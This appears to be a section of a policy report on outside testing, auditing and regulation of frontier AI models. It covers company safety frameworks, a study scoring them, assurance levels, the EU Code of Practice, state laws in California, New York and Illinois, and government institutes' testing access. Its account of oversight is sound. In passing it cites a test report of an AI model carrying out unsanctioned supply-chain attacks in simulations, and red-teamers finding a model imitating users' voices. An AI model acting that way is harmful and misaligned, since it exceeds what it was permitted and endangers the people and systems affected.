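Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be true, but the commitment is much harder to check because it depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals' unreleased models.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November to develop new protections, and that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is evidence that a company will delay a release for safety reasons, but not that an outside tester could force it to.

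### What the frameworks achieve

A published framework lets different testers test for the same things. If a company defines the ability that would worry it, an assessor can design a test for that ability, and the company can't easily dismiss the result as irrelevant. When one company commits to a step, it also becomes harder for competitors to claim that the step is impractical.

Outsiders can also check the promises in frameworks, if the promises are specific. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, but nobody could have identified it as a breach if the policy had said "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A company can respond to a missed commitment by relaxing it, but a public record of changes lets readers see this. Anthropic now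 also promises to commission an outside review about once a year. The review will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

GovAI describes developers' published frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The obvious objection to these frameworks is that a developer can set a threshold its models are unlikely to reach, decide for itself whether they have reached it, and rewrite the document if they have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how badly this has worked in other industries.

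Defenders of the frameworks can reply that developers know most about their own models, and that public thresholds written by a company are better than private ones or none. Outsiders can criticise the thresholds, run their own tests and point out when a company weakens its commitments. This reply is convincing where a framework is precise, but not where the company says only that it may consult outsiders as appropriate, because almost any decision would comply. It would help if someone outside the company, such as an independent reviewer, decided whether a model had crossed the developer's thresholds.

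### How one study scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how precise these documents are. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason and a suggestion for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

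Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk identification** | 16% | 47% |
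| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 54% |

The four ceilings average (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4 = 53.75%, which rounds to the overall figure of 54%. This suggests that each part counts for a quarter of the total, although the criteria within each part have their own weights. A company could score three times the median just by copying its competitors.

The study includes open-ended red-teaming in risk identification, as the way to discover risks that nobody has listed yet. Most companies scored near zero for their commitments to do this. The scores don't measure outside testing alone, but they show a large gap between practice and promises. Outside red-teamers have found unlisted risks, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, yet most frameworks concentrate on risks the company has already named, such as biological weapons and hacking.

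The companies also scored badly on independent internal checks, with seven of the 12 scoring zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company will score badly if it promises little, however thoroughly it tests, and could score well even if it breaks its promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper by one of the study's own authors, Siméon Campos. Anthropic has completely rewritten its framework since the study, so its 34% score does not apply to the current text.

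### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) to show readers how much confidence an outside report's conclusion deserves. That confidence depends on the auditor's access, how widely the auditor looked and how much the auditor had to take on trust. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues cover only the first of these, describing what a tester receives.

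At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover a single system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

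AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors take less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. That would require ways to verify, for example, that the model they examine is the one the company uses. The paper recommends that governments, philanthropists and developers fund research on such methods.

METR's November review looks like a step towards AAL-2 because METR had extensive private data. But the review examined only one section of one report, and AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company. OpenAI's embedded assessments also each cover only part of the company's work.

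Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. A conclusion that assumed a certain filter was running, for instance, would lapse once the developer replaced the filter. This would prevent a company from citing an old report to support a product that has changed a lot since.

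The paper suggests a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises accounting firms. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system. The new body would partly address this conflict of interest, because it would oversee those organisations too.

### What the law requires

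A law can require developers to have outsiders test their models, or it can require them only to disclose whether outsiders did so. Most of the American laws require only disclosure.

| Rule | Is outside testing required? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Underlying duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| **California, SB 53** | No, only disclosure | Since January 2026 |
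| **New York, RAISE Act** | No, only a published safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | An annual independent audit, which need not include an attack on a model | Law from January 2027; audits from 2028 |

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but lets them use their own staff. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary, adds testing by outsiders. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed.

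Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk the Code covers, in addition to running their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no one suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

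The exception for a failed search is reasonable, since there are few good evaluators. But it could become a loophole, because a company that offers poor pay, short notice and harsh publication terms may find that nobody suitable applies. Regulators should ask to see the terms the company offered as well as the result of the search.

Evaluators must have enough access, information, computing power and time (20 working days, for example). After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces and a version with minimal safeguards. Models that are no riskier than a comparable one are again exempt.

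Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if the evaluators act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy generally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. Technical retaliation would include an account ban, so the Code offers much of what the 2024 safe harbour proposal asked for. But it protects only evaluators who receive this access, so a researcher with an ordinary subscription can't rely on it.

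#### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply with that disclosure requirement by saying so.

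SB 53 gives some force to voluntary promises. If a developer's framework promises an outside test before every release, skipping the test could be a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small, since the law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

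Punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer may well suggest replacing "we will commission an external red team" with "we may consider external testing where appropriate". Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in compliance documents separate from its RSP, so California may not be able to enforce everything in the RSP. The compliance document is therefore the first place to look for what a company must do.

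New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A test that goes wrong may itself be a reportable incident, so contracts should require outside testers to notify the developer well within the 72 hours.

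Illinois goes further with a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can cover company records and staff interviews, which red-teaming does not, but an auditor might confirm that a company kept its promises without sending a prompt to a model. If the company has promised little, the auditor may have little to check. An annual cycle is also slow for an industry in which a company can release several models in a year.

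### Government testing

Government institutes could fill some of these gaps, but in Britain and the United States they depend on developers' consent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework followed an executive order of 2 June. The government invites companies to take part but can't compel them. The tests concern hacking, so passing them shows nothing about a model's biological weapons risk.

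Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary access, some of which it lost in September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them.

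According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an unnamed American official said the review was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US made the request partly "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners abroad.

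Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. AISI still had some access. On 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported results from tests of another OpenAI model before its public release, though AISI may have begun those tests before the White House made its request.

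The restriction seems to have been brief. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story published on 12 October, cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. That would let developers again give AISI early access without opposing the White House. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the evidence for the reversal is a single newspaper's report.

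AISI's later work fits that report, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of OpenAI's newest flagship with its cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't arrange this, so OpenAI had either resumed giving AISI special access or never stopped. The tests don't show whether AISI received the model before the public did, or whether Anthropic had resumed early access.

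If a system card doesn't mention AISI, the reason may be diplomatic and unrelated to the model's safety, and the developer should explain the omission. A developer that relies on one government institute for its outside testing can lose that testing at short notice, so it needs other assessors who are ready to take over.

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Office may use this power only when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The power therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will test a model before its release.
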